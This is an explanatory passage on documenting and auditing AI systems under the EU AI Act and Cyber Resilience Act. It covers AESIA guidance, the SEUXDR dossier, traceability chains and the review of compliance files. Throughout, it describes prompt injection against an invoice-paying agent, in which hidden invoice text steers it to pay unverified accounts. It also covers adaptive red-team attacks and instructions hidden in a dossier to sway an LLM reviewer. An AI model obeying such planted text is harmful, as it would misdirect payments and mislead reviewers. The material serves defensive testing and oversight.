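AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published guides that grew out of a regulatory sandbox, in which companies worked through the AI Act's requirements with the authorities. The guides aren't binding. In its cybersecurity guide, revised on 10 December 2025, AESIA (2025) expands Annex IV's five words on security into a list. The technical documentation should contain at least:

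- the AI cybersecurity plan, with its scope and objectives;
- the assets and actors;
- the vulnerabilities of the data to poisoning, and the controls against it;
- the vulnerabilities to adversarial attacks, and the controls;
- the vulnerabilities that come from defects in the model, and the controls.

The instruction manual should describe the risk of adversarial attacks, the controls against them and anything the deployer must do during installation. If the system displays indicators that it is working correctly, the manual should explain them in terms a non-specialist can follow.

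Elsewhere in the guide, AESIA tells providers to develop "a rigorous threat model". For each combination of actor, asset and vulnerability, it recommends recording who does the work, who answers for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. But the threat model isn't on the list of things to document. A provider that worked only from the list could produce separate inventories of assets, vulnerabilities and controls without describing an attack that connects them.

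The last three entries follow the attack types in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The invoice agent's team would probably put prompt injection under adversarial attacks, because hidden text is an input that makes the model make a mistake. No entry covers where data goes after it enters the system, so the team would have to add its source and sink inventory, perhaps next to the assets and actors.

AESIA doesn't expect expensive software. In one of its examples, a small company builds a system that decides on applications for public aid. The company lists its assets and actors in a matrix, using an ordinary office program, and shares it on its internal wiki. The actors include the sales staff who will promote the product. AESIA points out that an "unauthorised third party" can be an insider whose permissions don't match their job.

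A companion guide on technical documentation, also from AESIA (2025), is more useful for the individual records. A test record needs the date, the versions of the data and the AI system, the results and the signatures of the people responsible. Without the versions, a reviewer can't tell whether a test from March still applies to the model the company installed in June.

The guide describes an update sheet for documenting changes. In its example, an insurer and a bank complain that a system for recommending promotions is too slow, and the provider rebuilds part of it to run calculations in parallel. The sheet records the dates, the new version, the customers' complaint, each technical change and the four parts of the documentation that the provider had to revise. It should also compare test results from before and after the change.

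Under Article 18 of the AI Act, the provider must keep the file available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider in AESIA's example makes backups and deposits the access details with a notary for that period. The deposit is useful because everyone who knows the password could leave within ten years.

Test evidence probably suffers most from being compiled by hand. According to *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), most teams write their compliance reports separately from the code, so the evidence is six months old by the time an auditor asks for it. The paper extends OSCAL, a standard format for cybersecurity compliance records, with 16 properties for AI, so that software can produce the evidence while a model trains. It tests the design on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system. The invoice agent's team could more simply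 have its test program save every result with the current version numbers. A person would still have to read the results before signing them.

### TechOps and its users' complaints

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides free templates for the AI Act's technical documentation, one each for data, models and applications. Whoever is responsible for a dataset documents it once, and the documentation of every model and application that uses it refers to that record. Each version of a document stays unchanged after release, so a reader can reconstruct what the provider knew at the time.

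This division suits the invoice agent. The public invoice collection would have its own data document, and the documents for the reading model and the agent would refer to it. Most of the security records would go into the application template, which has places for data-flow diagrams, threat modelling, incidents and monitoring of the running system. The data template covers encryption, access rights and audit logs.

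Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people about the templates, mostly researchers and developers in industry, and revised them in three rounds. The main complaints were these:

- Eight people worried about entering the same information in several templates. Lucaj and colleagues responded by colour-coding the parts of the application template that come from the other two.
- Seven found the templates overwhelming for someone who works on only one task. Developers said that, in practice, they would mostly record what their tools could log automatically.
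- Thirteen were unaware of what the AI Act required them to document. The other two were legal researchers.
- Two saw no reason to record hyperparameters, the settings that control training.
- Two needed help in documenting a model without giving away intellectual property. The revised templates explain how to describe the type and architecture of a model while leaving out the fine-tuning strategy.

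The complaint about length is hard to answer, and Lucaj and colleagues concede that such thorough documentation takes time and may not be sustainable. Some participants found the templates easier to follow than existing questionnaires. But the interviews only collected opinions from a small group, recruited partly through participants' own contacts, and didn't measure how long the templates take to complete or test whether an assessor would accept the result.

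A company can make the dossier easier to maintain by recording each fact in only one place. The supplier register, for example, appears in the diagram, the asset list, the source inventory and several threats. If each of these contains only the code S4 and a link to the register's description, the team has one description to correct when the register moves to a new database.

### The SEUXDR dossier

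Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus, makes SEUXDR, a product that collects security logs from customers' computers and raises alerts. A language model reads the alerts and chooses responses, which small programs on those computers carry out. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how six engineers used CYBERFORT, an open-source compliance platform, to prepare the product's dossier in a pilot that began in October 2025. Three of the five authors work for Clone Systems, which also publishes CYBERFORT's code, so the paper is a company's account of its own product and tool.

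The work had six steps:

1. **Scope and classify.** The team put the central server, the AI component and the programs on customers' computers inside the boundary. It left out the customers' log sources, operating systems and infrastructure.
2. **Register assets.** Every part that could fail a legal requirement on its own got its own record. The AI component needed one because its support period and evidence differed from the server's.
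3. **Produce evidence.** Five scanners listed the software components, looked for known flaws and tested the code, the web interface and the network. The team added existing documents, such as audit logs and records of kill-switch tests. Each piece of evidence had a date, an owner and a hash of whatever the team had examined.
4. **Map to the law.** The team linked assets, risks, controls, policies and legal objectives, which made 1,775 connections.
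5. **Find gaps.** The team marked each objective as compliant, partially compliant or not assessed. Every gap got an owner, a due date and a condition for closing it.
6. **Export the audit pack.** The platform generated the reports that management would use to decide on conformity.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, SEUXDR is an "important" product of Class I. Clone Systems chose internal control, in which the manufacturer assesses the product itself. For Class I, the act allows this only if the manufacturer fully applies suitable harmonised standards, common specifications or a certification scheme. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it.

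The team recorded 30 risks and rated 12 critical, 14 high and 4 medium. It mapped 65 controls, 10 of them from a catalogue for AI, and used 25 policies. The AI component accounted for only 4 of the risks but 14 of the controls, as many as any other area. The dossier addressed 27 of the platform's 42 objectives for the Cyber Resilience Act. Addressing an objective does not mean meeting it, and Koutidis and colleagues say the pilot was not meant to establish conformity.

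They give two traceability chains, one for an ordinary security problem and one for the AI component:

| Link | Login chain | AI chain |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The server's programming interface | The model that chooses responses |
| Risk | Weak authentication (high) | Emergent properties of autonomous technology (critical) |
| Controls | Secure login settings; a second login factor for everyone | AI governance and internal controls; approval for privileged actions; tracking of changes to the response instructions |
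| Policy | Passwords | Risk management, change management and information security |
| Legal objective | Protection from unauthorised access | Minimal negative impact on other devices and services |
| Evidence | Exported settings, login records, screenshots | The model's decision logs, records of human approval, a kill-switch test, a plan for undoing actions |

The login chain is easy to check because an outsider can compare the exported settings with the policy. The AI chain starts from "emergent properties", which aren't an attack. SEUXDR's logs can contain text that an attacker wrote, such as the user name in a failed login, and the model reads the resulting alerts. Koutidis and colleagues list prompt manipulation among the threats, but neither chain follows text from a log to a command. A taint trace would treat the log entry as a source and the command as a sink. It would also lead a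 reviewer to the most important control on that path, which is that the programs on customers' computers run only commands from an approved list.

The platform generated seven artefacts. Five were reports on the legal assessment, the scans, the risks, the controls and the policies, and the sixth was a checklist of the legal objectives. The last was the EU declaration of conformity, which was unfinished because the lawyers hadn't completed their review.

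The team also rehearsed its response to an actively exploited vulnerability. A manufacturer that learns of one in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The engineers invented a vulnerability, found the affected component in the bill of materials and followed the links to the relevant controls and legal objective. They then drafted the notification and went through the steps for submitting it to the EU's reporting platform, all well within 24 hours.

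The records worked, but the team found three organisational gaps. Only one person had an account on the reporting platform, there was no template for telling customers, and nobody had written down who gives legal approval. The team fixed all three that week. A company could run the same exercise in an afternoon, and it seems to test a dossier better than reading it through.

Koutidis and colleagues found that most gaps in the pilot were in documentation. Typically a control existed, but nobody had approved the policy, filed the evidence or written down the deadline for fixing flaws. This is plausible for a security company run by engineers, but the team judged its own controls without an outside assessor. An assessor might have found that some controls were too weak, which would have been a gap in security as well. The most serious mistake was letting the scope change partway through, because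 every later record depends on the scope.

### A traceability chain for the invoice agent

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends that providers make the system's architecture and design traceable to risks and requirements. The invoice agent's records already have identifiers, so most of the work is to connect them. Suppose the company decides to sell the agent to other firms as installable software. The Cyber Resilience Act then applies, and one chain looks like this:

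| Link | Identifier | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Annex I, Part I, point 2(f) | Protect data and commands from manipulation that the user hasn't authorised |
| Threat | T-07 | Text in an invoice makes the agent pay an unverified account |
| Trace | F-02 | The invoice (S3) can affect the payment request (K1) only through an order number and an amount |
| Control | C-03 | The payment service refuses accounts outside the register |
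| Control | C-04 | The application compares the order number and amount with the purchase order |
| Test of C-03 | E-11, 2 November 2026 | The agent requests an unregistered account, and the service refuses |
| Test of C-04 | E-12, 9 November 2026 | Invoices with a wrong amount, an unknown order number and hidden instructions cause no wrong payment |
| Approver | Head of accounts | Accepted the risk in T-07 on 3 November and approved F-02 on 10 November |

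A reviewer can follow the chain from a legal requirement to its proof, and an engineer can follow it in reverse. If E-11 fails after an update, the engineer can find the threat that is open again, the legal requirement that the product may no longer meet and the manager who needs to know.

Building the chain also exposes a weakness in T-07, which lists four controls and only one test. The other three controls need evidence too:

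- The agent can't edit the register. Someone should try to edit it with the agent's credentials and record the refusal.
- An employee phones the supplier before changing an entry. The company should keep a log of the calls and compare it with a sample of the changes.
- The clerk approves large payments. Someone should send the payment service a large request without approval and check that it refuses.

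The head of accounts accepted a likelihood of 2, assuming that all four controls worked. The company should supply the missing evidence or raise the rating, and then ask for a new decision.

A careless team can build a complete chain that links a threat to a control that hardly affects it. SEUXDR's 1,775 connections don't show whether any particular control is strong enough. In the chain above, E-12 is weak evidence if its hidden instructions don't resemble anything a thief would write. A reviewer should therefore read a few of the tests.

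### Publishing the threat model or keeping it confidential

Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that companies should publish their threat models. Customers who connect a product to other systems could then see which attacks they have to handle themselves, instead of working it out with less information. Outsiders could also point out threats that the designers missed.

Public threat models already exist for the networking tool cURL, Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, and SecureDrop, a system through which sources send documents to journalists. Apple and Google published the risks and mitigations of their COVID-19 exposure notifications. Kohnfelder and Shostack think that publishing them improved a heated debate, because many objections had been to imagined designs.

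Kohnfelder and Shostack answer the objection that a threat model helps attackers by saying that it describes how a product is secure, not how to break it. If a company finds a passage too dangerous to publish, the passage probably describes a vulnerability that the company should fix. They add that secrecy offers limited protection against a determined attacker, and cite the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, whose operators presumably tried hard to keep its details secret.

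This reply is weaker for AI agents. A language model may obey hostile text, and its provider can't fix that weakness, so an accurate threat model for an agent will include it. The provider can limit what a hijacked agent reaches, as the invoice agent's payment service does, and can safely publish that design. But the taint trace also lists the paths that remain open. If untrusted text can still choose which email template the agent sends, publishing the trace would save a thief the time needed to discover that.

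Some details are dangerous to disclose even when the design is sound. If only payments over €10,000 need the clerk's approval, a thief who knows the limit can send an invoice for €9,900. A residual-risk acceptance can reveal which employee updates the register, so an attacker knows whom to deceive.

Kohnfelder and Shostack also overstate the legal pressure to publish. They describe the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to include the risk assessment in the technical documentation as "tantamount to requiring" publication. That documentation is for authorities and assessors, and the act doesn't require manufacturers to put it online. Manufacturers must give users a narrower set of information, including foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks. AESIA similarly wants the instructions for an AI system to list the threats inherent in its use. Providers therefore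 have to give customers some of the threat model, whatever they decide about the rest.

Kohnfelder and Shostack base their case for publication on experience and examples, not a formal survey, and leave measuring the costs and effects to future research. Showing the document only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement would preserve some benefits, but buyers couldn't compare products before contacting the seller, and independent researchers couldn't comment.

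When other companies build on a product, it seems right for the vendor to publish a redacted threat model and make the full dossier available to authorities and assessors. An in-house system such as the invoice agent has no customers who need the threat model, so the company gains little by publishing it. The company could still give the redacted version to its auditor or insurer.

### Producing the redacted version

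Kohnfelder and Shostack set out nine steps, which a small team can combine into a few passes through the document. The team collects the threat model and its supporting documents, reduces the detail to what an outsider needs, and removes unrelated internal material. It then takes out trade secrets and confidential information and adds an explanation wherever a deletion leaves a gap. Someone reads the result as an attacker would. The team then considers using a standard format, edits the text, and obtains final approval.

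Here is part of T-07 before and after redaction:

| Field | Internal version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Text in an invoice makes the agent pay an unverified account | The same |
| Assumption | The model may obey or believe any text it reads | The same |
| Control at the payment service | Refuses accounts outside the register; server name and software version | Refuses accounts outside the register |
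| Clerk's approval | Above €10,000 | Above a limit that each customer sets |
| Evidence | E-11, with the full test invoice and a link to the internal ticket | Tested on 2 November 2026 with a request for an unregistered account |
| Residual risk | A thief deceives or bribes the employee who updates the register | Someone may deceive or bribe whoever updates the register, so two people should approve each change |
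| Owner | Head of accounts, with name and telephone extension | The provider's security contact |

The published residual risk is more useful to a customer than the internal one because it includes an action the customer can take. It also keeps the unflattering assumption that the model cannot be relied on to resist hostile text, because a customer who believed otherwise might connect the agent to a payment service that accepts any account.

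The trace needs heavier editing. For F-02, the company can state in the public version that only an order number and an amount pass from the invoice to the payment request, and that the application checks both against the purchase order. It can leave out the extraction model's name and the log format. For paths that remain open, the company can describe the possible harm and the customer's precautions without giving the wording that got through in tests.

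Kohnfelder and Shostack advise against deleting threats just because the product fully deals with them. A reader who finds no mention of forged invoices, for example, can't tell whether the designers solved the problem or never thought of it. A company may omit a threat that no longer exists, perhaps because it removed the relevant feature. If it has to hide how a control works, it should still mention that the control exists.

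Readers who want only an overview can use a summary card. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) describes one that presents a system's intended use, technical features and risks without disclosing sensitive information. Its example is software that supervises students during exams. The card also has a machine-readable form, so a buyer's software could compare several products. A card for the invoice agent might state that the agent reads untrusted email and can request payments, but only to verified accounts. An engineer connecting the agent to a payment service would need more detail, so the card should link to the redacted threat model.

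The company can store the versions as AESIA's example provider does, with a public area for users and controlled access for the assessment body. The public version of T-07 should keep its number and state which product version it describes, so that when the internal record changes, the team can find the public text that also needs correcting.

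## How the records are checked

The invoice agent's dossier records what the team believes about its own system, and a reviewer has to check whether those beliefs are true. How much they can verify depends partly on method and partly on access, since some reviewers can read the source code and others see only what the provider sends them.

### Who checks, and what they may see

Under the European Union's AI Act, many high-risk systems need only internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system and no outsider takes part. *Annex VI* requires three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that the design process and the monitoring after release match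 the documentation.

The alternative is a notified body, an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, whether a provider needs one depends on why the system is high-risk:

- For most Annex III uses, such as employment, education and credit assessment, the provider uses internal control. The Commission can change this later.
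- For biometric systems, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- For products such as medical devices and lifts, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product.

If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027 and the Commission has issued no common specifications, providers of high-risk biometric systems will need an outside assessment. The market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on products already in use, assesses systems meant for the police or immigration authorities.

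In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at Germany's accreditation body identify two gaps in the route through product law. They object that a product counts as high-risk only if the law covering it already requires an outside assessment, even though adding AI may be what makes the product dangerous. They also found that several product procedures included no audit of the quality management system. The European Union's Digital Omnibus has since made that audit part of the assessment.

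| Reviewer | When they check | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | Before release | Everything the provider has, but not a supplier's secrets |
| Notified body | Before release, then periodically | Documentation, datasets and premises; the model as a last resort |
| Market surveillance authority | Usually after release | Documentation and datasets; source code as a last resort |
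| Customer | Before buying, or as the contract allows | The instructions, and whatever the contract grants |
| Hired auditor | When the company or a law, such as the one in Illinois, asks for an audit | Whatever the contract or that law grants |

Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities both normally begin with documents that the provider wrote. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It gets access to the model's parameters only after all other reasonable means of verification have failed. The European Commission's *Article 74* similarly gives a market surveillance authority access to the source code only if the authority needs it to assess conformity and has exhausted the provider's documents and data or found them insufficient. General market surveillance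 law also lets the authority visit unannounced, or obtain a product under a cover identity and take it apart.

A customer usually has only its contract to rely on. But a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and under the Omnibus it can ask the original provider for documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless the original provider ruled out high-risk use.

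Even the provider's own reviewers can lack evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on a recruitment system that uses another company's general-purpose model. The system's provider has to prove conformity, but the model's developer holds much of the technical information needed to do so.

The invoice agent isn't high-risk, so nobody outside the company has to review it. The company should still choose a reviewer who didn't build the agent and doesn't report to the head of accounts, who accepted its risks.

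### Process checks and tests

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, by Alessio Buscemi and colleagues, lists things a reviewer can check. It groups the Act's duties into 11 requirements, divides these into 48 parts and assigns 66 activities to those parts. It also labels each activity by whether it examines data, models, processes or the final product.

Each activity is either a "control", which examines procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. These "controls" are different from safeguards like C-03, the payment service's check against the register, so "process check" is a clearer name. Of the 66 activities, 53 are process checks and 13 are tests. Some questions need a process check. For example, testing the invoice agent won't show who has the authority to change its payment rules.

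The table on robustness and safety is thin on attacks. It has seven activities, and six of them mainly concern failures that need no attacker:

- stress testing;
- watching for changes in the data;
- causing faults on purpose;
- keeping spare components;
- handing control to a person when the system fails;
- checking that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

The seventh is red teaming, where the reviewer examines "whether adversarial testing is conducted". A provider could satisfy that wording even if its system failed the test. The table has no separate activities for data poisoning or the other attacks in Article 15(5). Encryption, access rights and data lineage appear under privacy, but none of the 66 activities involves tracing hostile text to the actions it could influence. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that the mapping is exhaustive and encourage others to extend it, which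 anyone reviewing an agent will have to do.

The example used to illustrate the mapping is a system that Scania, the Swedish vehicle manufacturer, is developing to monitor the network inside a vehicle and flag possible cyberattacks. Some entries in the Scania table describe finished work, such as tests with synthetic attacks that included manipulated messages in PTP, the protocol that keeps a network's clocks synchronised. Other entries in the same column are instructions, such as to "ensure the IDS [intrusion detection system] has a fallback mode". Counting the filled cells would therefore overstate how much of the work is finished.

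A careful reviewer would find other problems. The entry for red teaming doesn't give the number of attacks or how many the system detected. The entry for model calibration covers confidence intervals and adjustable thresholds, but not whether the model is right as often as its confidence suggests. The numbering is also inconsistent. M4.4 refers to datasheets in the mapping but to model cards in the Scania table, so someone following that identifier would reach the wrong evidence.

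The case is an illustration, not a conformity assessment. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the AI Act currently has no procedure for assessing AI systems that are high-risk because of vehicle law.

### Comparing the file with the system

The review of the invoice agent can start with the file alone. The reviewer checks that all twelve items are there, that they describe the same version and that no required field is empty. They should also recalculate any figures they can from the file. The original trace table has four sources and three sinks, which makes 12 pairs. The team has since recognised memory and the purchase orders as sources and the model vendor as a sink, which brings the total to 24 pairs. A table that still lists only 12 pairs is incomplete. Other failures at this stage are an endorsement that consists only of the word "validated", and a threat like T-07 with four controls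 but only one test.

The reviewer then compares the diagram with what is actually running, using three kinds of evidence:

- The deployed code and settings show which tools the agent has. A failure would be a calendar tool that a developer added in the summer and nobody drew.
- The permissions show what a hijacked agent could do, even if it has never done it. A failure would be a database account that can edit the supplier register, when T-07 relies on the agent being unable to.
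- The network traffic shows where data went during the period of the recording. A failure would be a connection to an outside logging service that receives the whole context. If the traffic is encrypted, the reviewer may see only the destination and need the application's logs to learn what it sent.

The reviewer should take this evidence from the live system. A test copy may have stricter permissions, and an export prepared by the team shows only what the team chose to include.

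The reviewer next checks the traceability chains in both directions. Going forwards, they pick a legal requirement, follow it to a threat, a control and a test, and then open the test result. The chain fails if it leads to a test of another version, or to a test that would have passed without the control. Going backwards, they pick a payment from last month's log and look for the trace record that permits it, then for the threat behind that record. The backward check finds things that the file omits. For example, it would find a refund that the agent paid when no record covers refunds, which the forward check could miss because every chain in the file could still be complete.

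Reviewers need to sample a large file. If 5% of the 1,775 connections in the SEUXDR dossier were faulty, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer has to draw the sample, because a provider will choose good chains. It also makes sense to check every chain that ends at a payment and sample only the rest.

### Repeating a trace and planting test data

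A second analyst repeats the trace with the diagram and access to the system, but without the first analyst's table. The second analyst lists the sources and sinks, assigns the labels and identifies which pairs need a decision. If the two analysts disagree about a label, the definition of "untrusted" is probably too vague. If one lists a source that the other missed, the inventory was incomplete.

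The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many sources both analysts missed. Suppose the first analyst finds 12 sources, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second analyst found 8 of the first analyst's 12, or two thirds. If the second analyst's 10 sources are also two thirds of all the sources, there are 15 in total. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is probably too low here, because a source that is hard for one analyst to notice is usually hard for the other too.

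A reviewer can check the trace against the running system by planting test data. They put one unique code in an invoice and another in the register entry of an invented supplier. They ask the agent to handle the invoice and to write to a different supplier, then search for both codes everywhere the data could have gone, including payment requests, outgoing emails, memory notes, logs, backups and the requests sent to the model vendor. They should search again a week later, after the agent has read its saved notes.

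The test fails if a code turns up somewhere the trace doesn't allow. For example, the code from the register might appear in an email to another supplier, or in an error log that the whole company can read. The test also fails if a code arrives where the trace predicted but without its label, for example in a memory note no longer marked "untrusted". Any planted bank account should belong to the company, so that a failed test doesn't send money to a stranger.

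A missing code is weaker evidence, because the model may have paraphrased the text. The reviewer can check for the influence of paraphrased text by running the same task with two versions of an invoice that differ in one detail, such as whether the supplier calls the matter urgent. According to the trace, only the invoice's order number and amount should affect the payment request. If the agent pays the "urgent" version sooner, the supplier's wording has influenced the timing, and the trace is wrong or incomplete. Each version needs several runs because models give different answers to the same input.

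### Attacking the controls

The reviewer should attack a control directly before attacking it through the model. For C-03, they use the agent's credentials to send the payment service a request with an unregistered account. They then try edge cases: an account number with extra spaces, an account that belongs to a different supplier, two simultaneous requests, and a request while the register is offline. The worst result would be that the service pays even when it can't reach the register. C-03 is ordinary code that follows a fixed rule, so reading it and trying a few dozen cases can give strong evidence of whether it works.

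A model's resistance to prompt injection is different, because nobody can read off from the code what it will do. The reviewer can only try attacks and count. Suppose 60 attempts all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049.

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.9%. At that rate, 1,000 hostile invoices would succeed 49 times. If one of the 60 attempts had succeeded, the bound would be about 7.7%. Lower bounds take many more attempts:

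| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and representative of the attacks the agent will face. Sixty rewordings of one trick aren't independent, since whatever stops one will probably stop the others. Attacks from a public collection aren't representative if the developer trained the model to resist them.

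An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption. Suppose one wording in 1,000 always works and the others never do. Sixty random attempts have only about a 6% chance of including it, so the reviewer will probably see 60 failures. The bound they report is correct, because the average success rate is 0.1%. But a thief tries wordings one after another and learns from the refusals instead of choosing at random. Once they find the wording that works, they use it on every later invoice and succeed 100% of the time.

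A reviewer should also give skilled testers knowledge of the design and a fixed amount of time to adapt their attacks. This gives no percentage, but the report can state how many hours the testers had, what they knew, which model version they attacked and how soon they first succeeded. It should record separately whether the model followed the testers' instructions and whether money moved. If the model followed them 12 times and the payment service blocked all 12 requests, the control worked and the team was right not to rely on the model.

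### Language models as reviewers

Reviews take time, so providers and assessors want to hand some of the reading to AI. Notified bodies are among those already using it, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that an assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, and tests how well language models judge compliance files.

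Real files are mostly confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of invented high-risk systems. The excerpts cover eight uses, including credit scoring and exam supervision, and each concerns one of five articles of the AI Act. The researchers told the model to make about two thirds of the systems violate the article. Three people from a group of six with legal training rated each excerpt for realism and for the probability of compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The median realism rating was 4 out of 5.

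Ten language models then scored the same excerpts. The table compares scores from some of these models with the median human score. Agreement is a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a positive bias means the model was more lenient than the experts.

| Model | Agreement | Average error, in points | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
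| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. o3 mini was more lenient, scoring higher than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower on 1.7%. Leniency is more worrying than the models' average errors suggest, because a reviewer who wrongly passes a system does more harm than one who asks an unnecessary question. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but its other results got worse.

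These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. But even a stronger model would be limited by seeing only the documentation, which is the main limit of the test. A model that reads "the agent can't edit the register" can't tell that the database account permits it. The excerpts were also short and synthetic, and real assessors can ask questions. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could write their documentation to get a good score from a model. A dishonest provider could also hide instructions in the dossier, as the thief did in the invoice. An assessor who uses a language model should therefore treat the dossier as an untrusted source and not base any decision on the model's verdict alone.

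Later work tests other parts of the assessor's job. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked eight assistants, five of them built for such work, 110 open-ended questions about the AI Act. The questions test knowledge of the law, which an assessor needs, but not the ability to judge a file. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) measures how much of the law existing compliance checkers cover.

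*Governance-as-Code* (2026) replaces the model's judgement with 43 criteria that software can check, and shows the code and the thresholds. This makes results repeatable and easy to dispute, but they may still be legally wrong because the thresholds follow the researchers' own reading of the Act. The researchers tried the criteria on only two systems, and acknowledge that the robustness checks are only as good as the attacks supplied.

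### Whether reviewers agree

The human scores in AIReg-Bench also show how much reviewers disagree. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers consider this too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two reviewers, one consistently strict and one consistently lenient, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. For one credit-scoring system, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 on risk management. Average disagreement was highest on data governance and on Article 15, which contains the security requirement.

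The experts included law students, and few were specialists in the AI Act. Professional assessors with a common checklist might agree more, but a provider's result on security may still depend partly on who reads the file. An assessment body can reduce this variation by having two people score a sample separately and discuss their differences before seeing the rest. It can also ask for facts where possible, since two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether the payment service refused a request than on whether its security is "appropriate".

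### Who pays the reviewer, and whether audits reward paperwork

A provider that needs a notified body normally chooses one and pays it. Notified bodies must be independent and impartial, and should preferably prove their competence through accreditation. But Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

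Some of the best evidence on auditor bias comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. Bias may be harder to catch in AI audits, because the adequacy of a threat model is partly a matter of opinion and can't simply be measured again like a chimney's emissions.

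The Digital Omnibus goes part of the way towards the Gujarat arrangement for one group of systems. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the Act requires an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body. The Commission can withdraw the task from a body that does it badly, but the provider still pays that body directly.

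Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, so organisations learn to produce whatever is easy to audit. For example, the French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was assessing its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*, TÜV Rheinland visited eight times in ten years, always by appointment, and never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to inspect records or test devices, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply.

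Defenders of documentation can reply that a written claim gives a reviewer something to disprove. T-07 depends on the agent being unable to edit the register. Without that claim, a reviewer who found that the agent had permission to edit it might take this for an ordinary setting. Procedures also affect what happens between tests, such as whether anyone reads the alerts. This is a good reply as long as the reviewer tries to disprove the claims. The AI Act makes that easier than the rules in the PIP case did, because a notified body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out its own. But a body that is easily satisfied need not test anything, and the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how strict these bodies will be. A customer can judge a particular audit by checking the report for findings that could only have come from the running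 system, such as a permission that isn't in the diagram or a planted code in the wrong log.

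## Keeping the records correct after changes and incidents

A review covers one version of a system, and agents change often. A developer can give the invoice agent a new tool in an afternoon, and the vendor can replace the model overnight. After either change, the dossier describes an earlier version of the system.

### Changes that make a record false

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) distinguishes four layers at which a change can alter an AI system's risks: the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the people responsible. The table below covers all four. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

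| Change | Redo in the threat model | Redo in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Add its data flows and any outside party to the diagram, and look for threats at each | Add a sink for what the tool sends or does and a source for what it returns, then fill in every new pair |
| New model version | Repeat tests that depended on the model's behaviour | Repeat any estimate of which inputs influence the output |
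| New data source | Add the people who can write to it to the list of actors | Label it and fill in its row |
| New memory feature | Add the data store, and consider planted notes | Treat it as a sink and a source, and check that labels persist |
| New permission | Revisit every threat whose controls relied on the agent lacking it | Check whether an existing sink can now do more harm |
| New system prompt | Look for controls that existed only as instructions in the old prompt | Check whether the prompt now includes outside or confidential data |
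| Changed safeguard | Rate the threats it addresses again | Reopen every endorsement that relies on it |
| New owner or approver | Ask the new owner to accept the residual risk | Check who can now write to the trusted sources |

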